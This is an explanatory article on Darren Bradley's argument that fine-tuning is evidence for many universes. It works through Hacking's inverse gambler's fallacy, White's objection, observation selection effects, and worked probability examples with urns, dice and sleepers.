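# Darren Bradley on whether fine-tuning is evidence for many universes

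## Why would fine-tuning suggest many universes, and why is the inference called a gambler's mistake?

Fine-tuning is the claim that only a very small share of the possible constants and initial conditions of a universe would permit life. The constants are numbers, such as the strength of gravity or the mass of the electron, that physicists have to measure because no accepted theory fixes them. The initial conditions are properties of the universe at its beginning, such as its density. Some physicists and philosophers infer from fine-tuning that ours is one of many universes with different constants, which is called the many-universes or multiverse hypothesis.

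The philosophers Ian Hacking (1987) and Roger White (2000) objected that this inference repeats a mistake that gamblers make about dice. The philosopher Darren Bradley defended the inference in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* (2009). They disagree about whether the fact that our universe permits life raises the probability of the many-universes hypothesis at all. Nobody in the dispute holds that fine-tuning proves that other universes exist, and a reader could side with Bradley while still thinking other universes unlikely.

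### The physics behind the claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry includes the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, among its examples. If this force were more than about 50 per cent stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe. If it were weaker by a similar amount, stars would have made few elements heavier than hydrogen, perhaps none. If gravity were much weaker, galaxies, stars and planets would not have formed. The most extreme figures concern the cosmological constant, which measures the energy density of empty space. Theory suggests a value between 10^50 and 10^123 times the real one, but galaxies could form only if the value were at most a few powers of ten above the real one.

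Some physicists do not accept that the universe is fine-tuned for life. Victor Stenger complained that fine-tuning calculations change one constant at a time and ignore what happens when several change together. The astrophysicist Luke Barnes replied with a review of studies that do vary several at once, and concluded that the life-permitting range is probably still very small. The astrophysicist Fred Adams thinks the range is considerable, and that some changes, such as slightly weaker gravity, might have given life more opportunities.

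A small range of values also does not by itself imply a small probability. On the usual view of physical possibility, the constants could not physically have had other values, so those values have a physical probability of zero and the actual ones have a probability of 1. Spreading probability evenly over every number a constant could logically take doesn't help either, because any finite range then gets probability zero, however wide it is. Recent writers therefore tend to mean that someone who did not know that life exists would not rationally expect life-permitting constants. This reading has its own difficulty, because we all know that life exists.

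### From one double six to many universes

Bradley introduces the argument for many universes with dice. A single throw of a pair of dice has a 1 in 36 chance of coming up double six. With two throws, the chance of at least one double six is a little over 1 in 20. So learning that someone rolled at least one double six is some evidence that there was a second throw. If universes are like throws and life-permitting constants are like a double six, then the existence of life is likewise some evidence for many universes.

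"Evidence" here has its meaning from Bayesian confirmation theory, where E confirms a hypothesis H when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is greater than P(H). For any hypothesis not already certain or ruled out, that happens exactly when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Learning E multiplies the odds on H by the ratio of those two probabilities. A confirmed hypothesis can still be very improbable. For example, if E is forty times more probable given H than given not-H, and H starts with a probability of one in a million, learning E raises it to about one in 25,000.

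Bradley's calculation compares one universe with two. Let b be the probability that any given universe permits life, and let E be the statement that at least one universe does. If there is one universe, E has probability b. If there are two, it has probability 1 − (1 − b)², or 2b − b². Starting from a probability of 1/2 for each hypothesis, the probability of a single universe after learning E is

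b / (b + 2b − b²) = 1 / (3 − b).

When b is tiny, the probability of a single universe is close to 1/3, so the probability of two universes rises from 1/2 to about 2/3. The formula also shows that the argument doesn't require b to be tiny. Even when b is 1/2, the probability of a single universe falls to 0.4. If Adams is right that the life-permitting range is wide, the confirmation is weaker, but it disappears only when b is 1 and every possible universe permits life.

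### Setting aside our own existence

The calculation assumes that E initially had a probability below 1. The philosopher Elliott Sober challenged this assumption in 2003. He argued that, given our existence, the constants must permit life, so life-permitting constants have probability 1 whichever hypothesis about the universe is true. A fact that is equally probable on every hypothesis favours none of them. Sober was writing about the argument from fine-tuning to a divine designer, but his objection would apply equally to the argument for many universes. It appeals to an observation selection effect, a limit on what we could have observed, since we could never have observed a lifeless universe.

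The usual reply is a story that the philosopher John Leslie made famous. A prisoner stands before a firing squad, the marksmen shoot, and the prisoner finds himself alive. Although he could not have found himself dead, his survival seems to give him good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Bradley takes Sober to deny this, and finds the denial highly implausible. Monton (2006), in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, instead reports Sober's view to be that the prisoner may revise his opinion, because we have data on how people behave but none on how universes come about. Monton replies that the probabilities in the argument are degrees of belief, which don't need a record of past universes. Sober later changed his position.

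Monton gives a counterexample that doesn't involve marksmen. God tells you that a closed box holds a ball, and that a random number from 1 to 20 determined both the ball's colour and whether the universe would permit life. If the number was from 1 to 9, God made a lifeless universe and put a black ball in the box; if it was 10, the universe was lifeless and the ball white. If the number was from 11 to 19, the universe was life-permitting and the ball white; if it was 20, the universe was life-permitting and the ball black. Ten of the twenty numbers go with a white ball, so if you ignored the fact that the universe permits life, you would put the probability of white at 0.5. But since the universe does permit life, the number must have been from 11 to 20. Nine of those ten numbers go with white, so the right answer is 0.9. You were certain all along that the universe permits life, and could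 not have observed otherwise, yet taking that fact into account raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

According to Monton, Sober's objection goes wrong because of the problem of old evidence. If evidence E already has probability 1, then P(H | E) equals P(H), so E cannot confirm any hypothesis H. Yet astronomers knew the rate at which Mercury's orbit slowly turns before Einstein proposed general relativity, and physicists still counted it in the theory's favour. The standard remedy is to suppose that one does not fully believe E, work out what one's other probabilities would then be, and check whether learning E would raise the probability of H. Monton calls the probabilities under this supposition ur-probabilities. Bradley adopts the remedy and asks readers to "suspend your belief that you exist" and to consider that there might have been no universe with the right constants.

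This is an odd request, and it is hard to say what a person in doubt about their own existence should think about anything else. Monton shows that the answer depends on what else we assume they know. If they know the laws of physics but not the constants, the discoveries about fine-tuning are news to them. But the discoveries change nothing for someone who knows what kinds of particle there are but not the laws, because laws quite unlike ours are then possible too. In both cases, the fact that the universe permits life raises the ur-probability of the hypothesis under test (for Monton, the existence of God). What we assume the person knows affects only whether the physics adds to the evidence we already had.

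Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, avoid part of the oddity by treating the starting probabilities as measures of how strongly some propositions support others, rather than as anyone's beliefs. One can model these probabilities on physical chances, as if a lottery had settled the constants. Both critics of the many-universes inference can accept this. Their objection is about which fact we should take as our evidence once we set our existence aside.

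### Hacking's gambler

Hacking was criticizing the physicist John Wheeler's idea that the universe repeatedly expands, collapses and starts again with new constants, so that each universe is like a new roll of the dice. In Hacking's story, an onlooker asks a gambler whether the coming roll is the first of the evening or one of many. The gambler asks to see the roll before betting on the answer. After seeing a double six, the gambler concludes that there have probably been quite a few rolls already.

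The gambler's fee bought him no useful information, because the chance of a double six on this roll is 1/36 whether it is the first of the night or the thousandth. Seeing one should not change the odds that there have been many rolls. Hacking gave the name "inverse gambler's fallacy" to the mistake of inferring, from a striking result on one observed trial, that there have probably been many trials. In the ordinary gambler's fallacy, somebody sees a long run of rolls without a double six and concludes that one is due. That person reasons from past rolls to the next, while Hacking's gambler reasons from the present roll to past ones, and both forget that the rolls are independent.

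Hacking argues that someone who infers earlier universes from the life-permitting constants of this one makes the gambler's mistake. The philosopher Philip Goff made the same charge in *Our Improbable Existence Is No Evidence for a Multiverse* (2021), published in *Scientific American*, using an example of dice in a casino.

Hacking's story is consistent with the arithmetic of Bradley's dice. Many rolls make it more probable that somebody has rolled a double six, but not that this particular roll is one. Hacking concluded that the gambler mistakenly treats the specific fact as if it were the general one. Bradley agrees that the gambler errs, but attributes the error to how the gambler came to see that roll.

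### White's model

White made the reasoning explicit and applied it to many-universes hypotheses in general, whether the universes come one after another or exist side by side. He assumes that there are n equally probable configurations of constants and initial conditions, that only one of them permits life, and that each universe gets its configuration at random, independently of the others. He uses "Alpha" to name the particular universe we live in, and the name would still refer to that universe if its properties were different. Alpha therefore had only a slim chance of containing life, and might have had no inhabitants.

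With k universes, the probability that some universe permits life is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k, which increases with k. The probability that Alpha permits life is 1/n, and on White's assumptions it doesn't depend on how many other universes there are. In an example with n = 100, the hypotheses of one universe and of fifty universes each start with a probability of 1/2.

| Evidence | Probability if there is one universe | Probability if there are fifty | Probability of fifty universes after learning it |
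|---|---|---|---|
| Some universe permits life | 0.01 | about 0.39 | about 0.98 |
| Alpha permits life | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A defender of many universes might reply that we know both statements, since the second entails the first, and that we may as well use the one that bears on the question. White answers with an example. Suppose I am sick and want to know why, and someone proposes that Adam may have drunk too much last night. If I had heard only that somebody is sick, that might be some evidence that he did. But I know that I am the one who is sick, and Adam's drinking does not make my sickness more likely. "Somebody is sick" follows from what I know, but it would be a mistake to reason from this weaker statement alone, because one has to use one's total evidence.

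The figures in the table show what the mistake would be. If we first learn only that some universe permits life, the odds on fifty universes rather than one rise by a factor of about 39.5. Then we learn that Alpha permits life. If there is only one universe, this follows from what we already knew. If there are fifty, the probability that Alpha permits life, given that at least one universe does, is 0.01 divided by 0.395, or about 1 in 39.5. Learning that Alpha permits life therefore exactly cancels the earlier increase in the odds.

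Isaacs and colleagues, who defend the many-universes inference, fully accept White's point about total evidence. They doubt the other half of his argument, that the probability of "Alpha permits life" is 1/n regardless of how many universes there are. In their toy model, universes carry labels on the outside, where the inhabitants cannot read them. Roger lives in Universe One and names his universe Alpha. Universe One had a 1/n chance of containing life, but Roger does not know that Alpha is Universe One, so this chance does not determine what probability he should give to "Alpha contains life".

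A second name, "Beta", stands for Universe One if that universe contains life or is the only one there is, and otherwise for Universe Two. Even if Beta is in fact Universe One, which has a 1 in 100 chance of life, the probability one should have given beforehand to "Beta contains life" if there are two universes is 0.0199, the chance that at least one of them contains life. "Alpha" is a less clear case than "Beta", and Isaacs and colleagues do not claim that this example alone refutes White. But it does show that the randomness of the constants is not enough to justify the figure of 0.01 in the table's second row, under fifty universes.

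White later regretted relying on the name "Alpha". In a 2003 postscript, he restated the argument in the first person: what I observe is evidence of other rolls only if those rolls make it more likely that I would observe it. This version draws attention to how an observer comes to be in a particular universe, which is where the analogy with dice fails. Hacking's gambler would have seen the roll whatever number came up, but nobody could have observed Alpha if it were lifeless. Sober thought this meant our evidence had no force, and White's figure of 1/n doesn't account for it.

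## How does Bradley answer the charge?

Bradley holds that whether a double six is evidence of other throws depends on how someone came to find it, not on whether the evidence is about one specific throw or only about some throw or other.

The idea was about twenty years old by 2009. In *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, Goff credits John Leslie and P. J. McGrath with the first replies of this kind. In 1988 they independently accused Hacking of ignoring the fact that nobody could have observed a lifeless universe. Bradley found that later writers had made similar points without explicitly saying how such limits on observation change the probabilities, so he set out to explain this.

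### Nets and urns

The physicist Arthur Eddington supplied the standard illustration in the 1930s. In his original, quoted in Butterfield's *The Multiverse* (2026), a scientist casts a net into the ocean and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Bradley changes the ocean to a lake and the length to six inches. If every fish in the catch is longer than six inches, that seems to be evidence that every fish in the lake is. But if the holes in the net let anything smaller escape, the catch would contain only long fish however many short ones were in the lake, so it supports the conclusion much less, or not at all.

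Bradley uses the term "selection procedure" for the way an object is picked for observation. A random procedure gives every object in the population the same chance of being picked. A procedure is biased toward a property if it yields an object with that property whenever there is one. *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* (Bradley 2012) uses this definition of "biased", which is much stricter than the everyday sense.

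The 2009 paper shows the difference with an urn example. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts one ball in the urn if it lands heads, or two if it lands tails. Another fair toss for each ball determines whether it is big or small. You then get one ball from the urn, and it is small. Is this evidence that the urn held two balls?

Suppose the ball came out through a hole too narrow for big balls. This procedure is biased toward smallness, because a small ball comes out whenever the urn contains one. If there is one ball, the chance that the urn contains a small one is 1/2. If there are two, the chance is 3/4, since only one of the four equally likely combinations has no small ball in it. The probability of two balls, given that a small one came out, is therefore

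(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/5.

Now suppose the hole is wide enough for any ball, and someone shakes the urn until one falls out. If the urn holds one ball, the ball that falls out is small with probability 1/2. If it holds two, the probability is still 1/2. A second ball makes it more likely that the urn contains a small one, but a big ball may fall out instead. These effects cancel exactly, so seeing a small ball fall out leaves the probability of two balls at 1/2.

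In either case you could truthfully say "a small ball came out", but your total evidence is that you learned of a small ball by a particular procedure. White insisted that we use our total evidence, and Bradley objects that the critics' description of it omits the procedure.

The narrow hole can also provide evidence against two balls. If nothing comes out, the probability of two balls falls to 1/3, because that outcome has a probability of 1/2 with one ball and 1/4 with two. Bradley (2010) points out in *Confirmation in a Branching World* that a biased procedure favours the larger population only if it finds what it is biased toward.

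The same paper notes that bias has opposite effects in the lake and urn examples. The fisherman wants to know what all the fish in the lake are like, and the net makes a catch of long fish unsurprising whatever the answer. In the urn example, the question is how many balls the urn holds, and the narrow hole means that each additional ball is another chance of getting a small one.

Bradley also requires that the size of the population not affect each object's chance of having the property, and that it be possible for no object to have it. If the urn were certain to contain a small ball, a small ball coming through the narrow hole would be no evidence of how many balls the urn held.

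### The gambler and the sleeper

Bradley divides the urn story into two stages. The "ontic" process determines what exists, here through the tosses that fill the urn. The "epistemic" process determines which existing things somebody observes, which here depends on the hole. Hacking's gambler considers only how many double sixes the evening is likely to produce and overlooks how this one came to be observed.

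Bradley compares two cases to show that this is the real mistake. In both, someone throws a pair of dice either once or a million times, and you don't know which. In case H, named for Hacking, you walk into the room just before a throw and see a double six. In case G, which Bradley takes from McGrath, you tell a friend to wake you only if a double six comes up, then take a nap. Your friend wakes you, and you see a double six.

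In case H, you are in the position of Hacking's gambler, and the double six had a probability of 1/36 on either hypothesis. In case G, the probability that your friend wakes you is 1/36 if there is one throw. If there are a million, it is 1 − (35/36)^1,000,000, which is so close to 1 that the difference would first show up after more than twelve thousand decimal places. Waking therefore multiplies the odds on a million throws by 36. If you thought the two hypotheses equally likely when you fell asleep, you should now give a million throws a probability of 36/37, or about 97 per cent. (Bradley's note on this case mistakenly uses 1/6, the chance of a six on one die. The odds would then rise by a factor of 6, so the slip does not affect the conclusion.)

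Case G counts against Hacking's diagnosis. You can name the throw in front of you, and the fact that this named throw is a double six is as specific as anything the gambler knows. The other throws had no influence on how these dice landed. Yet you plainly aren't committing the inverse gambler's fallacy in case G, as you would be if specific evidence made the inference fallacious.

General evidence does not support the inference either, if it comes from a random procedure. Suppose a visitor looks in on one throw, chosen without regard to the result, and will tell you "there has been at least one double six" only if that throw is a double six. The visitor then tells you this. The statement is general, but the chance of hearing it was 1/36 on either hypothesis, so it is not evidence of a million throws.

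Bradley explains case G through the two stages. The throw you are looking at is more likely to have taken place if someone threw the dice a million times than if they threw them once, because it might be, for example, the fiftieth throw. Given that it took place, you were more likely to see it than the other throws because it was a double six.

This explanation depends on your not knowing where the throw came in the series. Suppose your friend, who wakes you at the first double six, adds that it came up on the first throw. There was going to be a first throw on either hypothesis, with the same 1/36 chance of waking you, so you should go back to giving the two hypotheses equal probability. Specific information can therefore remove the confirmation if you learn from it that the object you observed would have existed anyway. Bradley denies that our universe is like a first throw, because he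 holds that Alpha is more likely to exist if there are more universes.

### From dice to universes

Bradley says that talk of a selection procedure is literal for balls drawn from an urn and metaphorical for our own place in the world. The metaphor helps us distinguish between something being true and our learning that it is true. The associated probabilities measure how strongly one should expect to learn something, not any physical chance of selection.

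Bradley holds that we are in a position like case G. However many lifeless universes there might be, we could not find ourselves in one. The key premise of the argument in the 2009 paper is that we discovered a life-permitting universe by a procedure biased toward such universes.

Given this premise, the earlier comparison of one universe with two describes our evidence, and the probability of a single universe is 1/(3 − b), where b is the chance that any given universe permits life. The example of the urn with the narrow hole uses the same calculation, with b equal to 1/2. When b is 0.1, the evidence has a probability of 0.1 with one universe and 0.19 with two, so the probability of a single universe falls from 0.5 to 1/2.9, or about 0.345.

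However improbable life is, a second universe can at most double the odds, because it adds only one more chance. With k universes, the odds rise by a factor of nearly k if life would still be unlikely to arise in any of them. The odds can never rise by more than a factor of 1/b, since the evidence cannot have a probability above 1. In case G, with a million throws, the factor is practically at its maximum of 36.

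The bias need not be total. Bradley considers that some freak coincidence could have produced us in a universe with the wrong constants, and replies that we need only be more likely to observe a universe with the right ones. We can check this with the urn. Suppose exactly one ball always comes out, but a small ball is twice as likely to come out as a big one when both are there. With two balls, the probability of getting a small one is 1/4 + (1/2 × 2/3), or 7/12. This is still more than the 1/2 for a single ball, so getting a small ball raises the probability that there are two balls to 7/13, about 0.54.

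Bradley suspects that the dispute persists largely because people are used to making different assumptions. In textbook examples of conditional probability, people usually assume that if a statement is true, we learn it, which amounts to a biased procedure. Statisticians usually assume random sampling. Bradley notes that Hacking himself, in a 1967 paper, called the step from a statement's truth to our learning it a "trifling idealization". But White can hardly have overlooked the assumption, since he considered McGrath's sleeper and rejected the comparison with our situation.

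### A procedure that breaks the rule

The 2009 paper defines a biased procedure as one that selects only objects with a given property. The 2012 definition instead requires that the procedure be certain to select such an object if there is one. Eddington's net fits only the 2009 definition, because it never brings up a short fish but might miss the long ones. A procedure that gives you a small ball if the urn has one, and a big ball otherwise, fits only the 2012 definition. The narrow hole fits both, so the result of 3/5 doesn't depend on which definition is used.

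In a note to the 2009 paper, Bradley admits an exception to the rule that success with a biased procedure confirms a larger population. Suppose someone draws one ball at random from an urn, shows it to you if it is small, and reports nothing if it is big. The procedure is biased by the paper's definition because you can only ever see small balls. Yet the probability that you see one is 1/2 whether the urn holds one ball or two, so seeing one doesn't change the probability that the urn holds two. A small ball is evidence of a second ball only if the second ball also makes you more likely to see something.

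Bradley sets this case aside as too "strange" to be a plausible model of how we observe our universe. But it is a fair model of what White believes. If we could have existed only in this universe, we would have observed it if it permitted life and nothing otherwise, regardless of what happened in any other universe. Bradley needs his separate argument against this view of our existence, because the note alone gives White no reason to abandon it.

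The 2012 definition rules out the exception, since a person who draws one ball at random may miss a small ball that is there. Applied to universes, however, the definition is too strict, because it would require that we exist and observe a life-permitting universe whenever there is one. A universe could have the right constants and still not contain us, for instance because no planet in it had the conditions for life to begin. Bradley grants this in the 2012 paper and gives a second version of the argument that does not need a fully biased procedure.

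### Allowing for the chance that we never exist

This version adds a number s, the probability that we observe a life-permitting universe if there is exactly one. It may be extremely small. If there is only one universe, it has to permit life and we have to come to exist in it, so the probability of our evidence is sb. If there are two universes, there are four possibilities:

| Which universes permit life | Probability | Probability when b = 0.1 | Probability that we observe a life-permitting universe |
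|---|---|---|---|
| Both | b² | 0.01 | s |
| Only Universe 1 | b(1 − b) | 0.09 | s |
| Only Universe 2 | b(1 − b) | 0.09 | s |
| Neither | (1 − b)² | 0.81 | 0 |

Multiplying the probability of each possibility by the last column and adding the results gives

sb² + sb(1 − b) + sb(1 − b) = sb(2 − b).

Dividing this by sb to compare the hypotheses cancels the s and leaves 2 − b, the same ratio as when the procedure was fully biased. The probability of a single universe is therefore again 1/(3 − b). If b is 0.1 and s is one in a billion, our existence would be astonishing on either hypothesis, but still 1.9 times as probable with two universes as with one.

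The model assumes that both universes have the same chance of permitting life and that these chances are independent. If the second universe always had the same constants as the first, it would not raise the chance that some universe permits life, so Bradley considers only multiverses whose constants vary. The zero in the table's last row follows from the assumption that nobody could mistakenly observe life-permitting constants in a universe without them. The model also assumes that a lifeless universe makes no difference to whether we exist in the other one.

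Bradley assumes that if both universes permit life, we are no more likely to exist than if only one did. This is the assumption least helpful to the multiverse hypothesis, but it weakens the argument only slightly. If two life-permitting universes doubled our chance of existing, the ratio would be 2 instead of 2 − b.

The most important assumption is in the third row, that if only Universe 2 permits life, we are as likely to exist there as we would have been in Universe 1. White would put a zero in that row, because he holds that Universe 1 is ours and we could not have existed in any other. The total would then be sb² + sb(1 − b) = sb, so the second universe would make no difference.

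For intermediate cases, let r be our chance of existing in Universe 2, when it alone permits life, as a fraction of our chance in Universe 1. The ratio then becomes 1 + r(1 − b). If r and b are both 0.1, the ratio is 1.09, and the probability of two universes rises only from 0.5 to about 0.52. The confirmation is weak, but it vanishes only when r is zero. The 2012 model therefore yields some confirmation even if we were not equally likely to exist in either universe, as long as there was some chance that we would have existed in the second if the first had been lifeless.

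## Could we have existed in a different universe, and does the argument depend on it?

White replied to case G, in which a friend wakes you only for a double six, with an alternative that Bradley calls case W. In case W there are an unspecified number of sleepers, and you know that you are one of them. Each sleeper has a partner who throws a pair of dice once and wakes the sleeper only for a double six. Your probability of waking is 1/36 whether there are two sleepers or two million, because only your own partner can wake you. So when you wake up, you learn nothing about how many sleepers there are.

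In both cases you can see only a double six. In case G any double six would have woken you, but in case W another partner's double six would have woken somebody else. White holds that our existence supports many universes only if there is a "converse selection effect", meaning that we are more likely to exist if there are universes besides Alpha. White denies that there is such an effect, because if another universe had permitted life instead of Alpha, other people would have lived there. The friend's instructions in case G link the number of throws to your waking, but no "mechanism" links the number of universes to our existence. White suggests that there could be such a link if we had once been disembodied spirits waiting for a suitable universe to appear.

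Case W is like the exception in Bradley's note, where you hear about a random draw only if the ball is small, because in both, only one fixed trial can lead to an observation.

### Could another universe have contained us?

Bradley thinks we could have existed in a different universe. Since we have set aside our knowledge that we exist, we have to ask what our existence would require. Perhaps it would take a planet with water and a species with a certain history and culture. Perhaps it would take the actual matter of our brains, or some simple property that can't be analyzed further. In Bradley's view, a different universe could have met any of these conditions. The chance that any one universe meets them is small, but the chance that some universe does grows with the number of universes. The possibility of existing in another universe is enough for the argument, so nobody has to arrange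 things as the friend does in case G.

White's position would follow from a strong version of the necessity of origins. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. The strong version adds that a person could not have originated in a different universe. Bradley finds this addition implausible and cites Neil Manson and Michael Thrush, who reply that even if you could not have had other parents, your parents, and theirs before them, might have existed in another universe. Bradley says that White does not endorse the strong version. Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, reads White as appealing to the necessity of material origins for support, while claiming to need only the absence of a mechanism.

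White also argues from duplicates. If there are enough universes, some probably contain people who are exactly like us but are not us, so a universe can have all the right qualities without our existing in it. Bradley accepts this, but replies that whatever would be sufficient for our existence might still have occurred outside Alpha. We take the duplicates to be other people because we already know that we live in Alpha, and we agreed to set that knowledge aside. Similarly, if your friend in case G will wake you at most once, being woken by this throw means that no other throw wakes you, but a different throw could have woken you instead.

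The duplicates make Bradley's view harder to defend. If having your qualities is never enough to make a person you rather than a copy of you, something else must, and it is unclear how a wholly separate universe could supply it. But White needs more than doubt here because, as Schell observes, he is committed to giving zero probability to our existing if Alpha is lifeless.

Suppose you are 90 per cent confident in White's view and 10 per cent confident that we were equally likely to exist in any universe. Suppose also that our chance of existing in the one-universe case is the same on both views, and that life is so rare that even 100 universes would probably all be lifeless. On White's view, we are no more likely to exist if there are 100 universes than if there is one. On the other view, we are almost 100 times more likely to exist. Weighting these by your confidence in each view gives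 about (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 100), or 10.9, so our existence raises the odds of 100 universes rather than one nearly elevenfold.

### If we could exist only in Alpha

Bradley also argues that the inference works without a converse selection effect. Suppose we could have existed only in Alpha. Then we exist only if Alpha does, and Alpha is more likely to exist if there are more universes.

Bradley illustrates this with case N, for "necessity". Each of a million people corresponds to one of a million possible throws of the dice. If there is one throw, only the person who corresponds to it goes to a laboratory. If there are a million throws, everybody goes. Each person in the laboratory takes a nap and wakes only if their own throw is a double six. You find yourself in the laboratory, fall asleep, and wake to see a double six.

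| Event | Probability if there is one throw | Probability if there are a million |
|---|---|---|
| You go to the laboratory | 1/1,000,000 | 1 |
| You wake, given that you went | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Both | 1/36,000,000 | 1/36 |

Your evidence multiplies the odds that there were a million throws by a million. This factor comes entirely from your going to the laboratory, because the 1/36 chance of double sixes is the same on both hypotheses and cancels. The factor would still be a million if everyone in the laboratory woke regardless of the dice. In case G, the factor was about 36 and came entirely from the rarity of double sixes.

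Someone who treats their presence in the laboratory as background knowledge is in the same position as a sleeper in case W, so waking gives them no further evidence about the number of throws. White and Bradley therefore reach different results partly because White calculates on the assumption that Alpha already exists.

### The premise that Alpha exists anyway

White's figure of 1/n for the probability that Alpha permits life assumes that Alpha exists whether there is one universe or fifty. If Alpha might not have existed, we have to multiply 1/n by the probability that it exists, which may depend on how many universes there are. White could allow that Alpha might not have existed, but Schell explains that White would still need its existence to be equally probable on both hypotheses.

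The philosopher Nick Bostrom found an odd consequence of White's model. The fact that some universe permits life supports many universes, but learning that Alpha permits life cancels that support. If we learned instead that a universe other than Alpha permitted life, we would be certain that there was more than one, because in this model a lone universe has to be Alpha. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of a 2002 book, Bostrom asks what we know about Alpha that could justify this difference. We know that we live there, but we could not have lived there unless it permitted life.

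The philosopher Cory Juhl proposed that every possible universe should have the same chance of existing. Suppose there are 1,000 possible universes. If only one exists, the chance that it is Alpha is 1/1,000. If fifty exist, the chance that Alpha is among them is 50/1,000. Alpha's existence then multiplies the odds of fifty universes against one by 50, and White's 1/n cancels just as the 1/36 did in case N. In a 2005 draft that Schell quotes, Bradley called it "chauvinism of the highest order" to suppose that our universe alone was bound to exist. In a note in the 2009 paper, he rejects as implausible both the claim that Alpha exists necessarily and the claim that it exists if any universe does.

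Draper, Draper and Pust give White a better reason for the premise in *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes* (2007). They read White as treating Alpha's existence as background knowledge because the question is whether fine-tuning supports many universes, not whether our universe's existence does.

Kenny Boyce, a philosopher, builds on this point in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*, a manuscript from 2023 or later. He argues that White's objection survives even if we could have existed elsewhere. If possible people are marbles in an urn and each life-permitting universe is one draw, more draws make it more likely that your marble comes out at some point, but not that it comes out on one particular draw. If drawn marbles aren't put back, yours may already be gone before that draw, but if it is still there, it is more likely to be drawn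 because fewer marbles are left. These effects cancel. So given that Alpha exists and permits life, your living there is no evidence of other universes.

Boyce also holds that, given Alpha's existence, its constants are independent of how many universes there are. Bostrom had pointed out that some theories violate this independence. The physicist Lee Smolin, for instance, suggested that universes produce offspring through black holes and pass on similar constants. If constants that permit life also tend to produce many black holes, then finding them in our universe would be evidence of more universes. Boyce grants this, but replies that White's objection is meant to block only support that comes from chance variation and an observation selection effect, and this support would not. In a second manuscript, *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, Boyce develops a general framework for assigning probabilities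 to statements such as "this universe is fine-tuned".

Boyce's results depend on taking Alpha's existence for granted. Doing the same with the throw in case G gives the wrong answer. If you took it for granted that the throw in front of you had happened, and still started with equal odds on one throw and a million, its landing double six would not be evidence about the number of throws. But waking is clearly evidence for a million, because you know about this throw only because you woke to see it. We know about Alpha only because we live in it, so Bradley has good reason not to treat its existence as background knowledge.

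### Does fine-tuning still matter?

Even if Bradley is right about Alpha's existence, case N has an awkward consequence. Bradley accepts that, if we could have existed only in Alpha, "the fact that Alpha exists at all", together with how we discovered it, confirms many universes, but Alpha's having the right constants does not. A note adds that this is why the constants sometimes seem irrelevant to the argument, and cites White's 2003 postscript. White objected there that this kind of reasoning would strongly support many universes even if our universe had turned out not to be fine-tuned.

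Bostrom illustrates the problem with a universe that contains nothing but chaotic light rays. If a universe supports the many-universes hypothesis just because it is more likely to exist when there are more universes, this one would support it too. Draper and colleagues raise the same difficulty for Rodney Holder, who imagined 100 possible universes, ten of which permit life. Our universe is 100 times more likely to exist if all 100 exist than if only one does, but that would still be true if all 100 permitted life. They call Holder's argument cosmological because it starts from the existence of our universe rather than from its constants. Juhl accepts that the inference does not need fine-tuning. His position is consistent, but it makes the physicists' discoveries about the constants irrelevant to the inference.

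Schell calls this the "promiscuity objection", and asks whether Bradley can avoid it by saying that we could have existed in any life-permitting universe. Schell finds that this works only if, given that some universe permits life, our chance of existing doesn't depend on how many universes there are. The strength of the confirmation then depends on how rare life-permitting universes are, and there is no confirmation if every universe permits life. But the condition is implausible. A universe might permit life and still lack our kind of nervous system, environment or history, so each further life-permitting universe would give us another chance to exist.

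We can see how much this matters by returning to the comparison of one universe with two from Bradley's 2012 paper, where b is the chance that a universe permits life and s is our chance of existing if exactly one does. Bradley assumed that two life-permitting universes would give us no better chance than one, so the ratio was 2 − b, which falls to 1 when b is 1. But suppose each life-permitting universe gives us an independent chance s of existing. The ratio is then

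[b²(2s − s²) + 2b(1 − b)s] / sb = 2 − sb.

If s is one in a billion, this is almost exactly 2 whether b is tiny or 1, so fine-tuning has practically no effect on the result. Bradley's original assumption gave fine-tuning its importance in the model. Schell notes that Bradley was not trying to answer the promiscuity objection. Schell's own solution is to reason as if one were a random observer, without deciding where one could have existed.

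If the argument for many universes relies on our existence, one could argue from existence directly. Draper and colleagues construct a "Cartesian argument" of this kind, on which "I exist" is more probable if there are more universes that might produce me. This holds even if I could have existed in only one possible universe, since that universe is more likely to be among many than to be the only one. The argument avoids White's objection, but Draper and colleagues see a serious problem with it. Nobody can rationally doubt their own existence, so if probabilities are rational degrees of belief, "I exist" has probability 1 on every hypothesis and supports none of them.

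The usual remedy for old evidence does not help here, because an astronomer might have been ignorant of Mercury's orbit but nobody could be ignorant of their own existence. Draper and colleagues leave open whether to accept that one's existence is never evidence or to give up the assumptions that lead to this result. One way out is to follow Isaacs and colleagues, who do not treat the starting probabilities as anyone's beliefs, so nobody has to be in the impossible state of doubting their own existence.

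### Goff's defence of the gambler's-fallacy charge

All the sleepers exist before anybody throws the dice, but we did not exist before our universe had its constants. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, corrects for this with a story about Jane, who discovers that the doctor who conceived her by IVF had resolved to fertilise the egg only if a pair of dice came up double six. Jane concludes that many other doctors must have been doing the same. This is a mistake, because throws for other eggs had no effect on what happened to hers.

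People often reply to Goff with a variant of the Jane case in which the doctor may have thrown the dice many times for the same egg. Jane would then be right to infer that there were probably many throws. But Goff points out that this is like our universe having had many attempts at getting the right constants, whereas the many-universes hypothesis is about other universes.

Jane's story is convincing largely because we readily accept that she could not have come from another egg. Bradley denies that we are tied to our universe in the same way, so the story does not settle the dispute. Jane's discovery that her doctor threw dice at all also resembles the trip to the laboratory in case N. It gives her some evidence that the practice is common, but learning that the dice landed on a double six gives her no further evidence.

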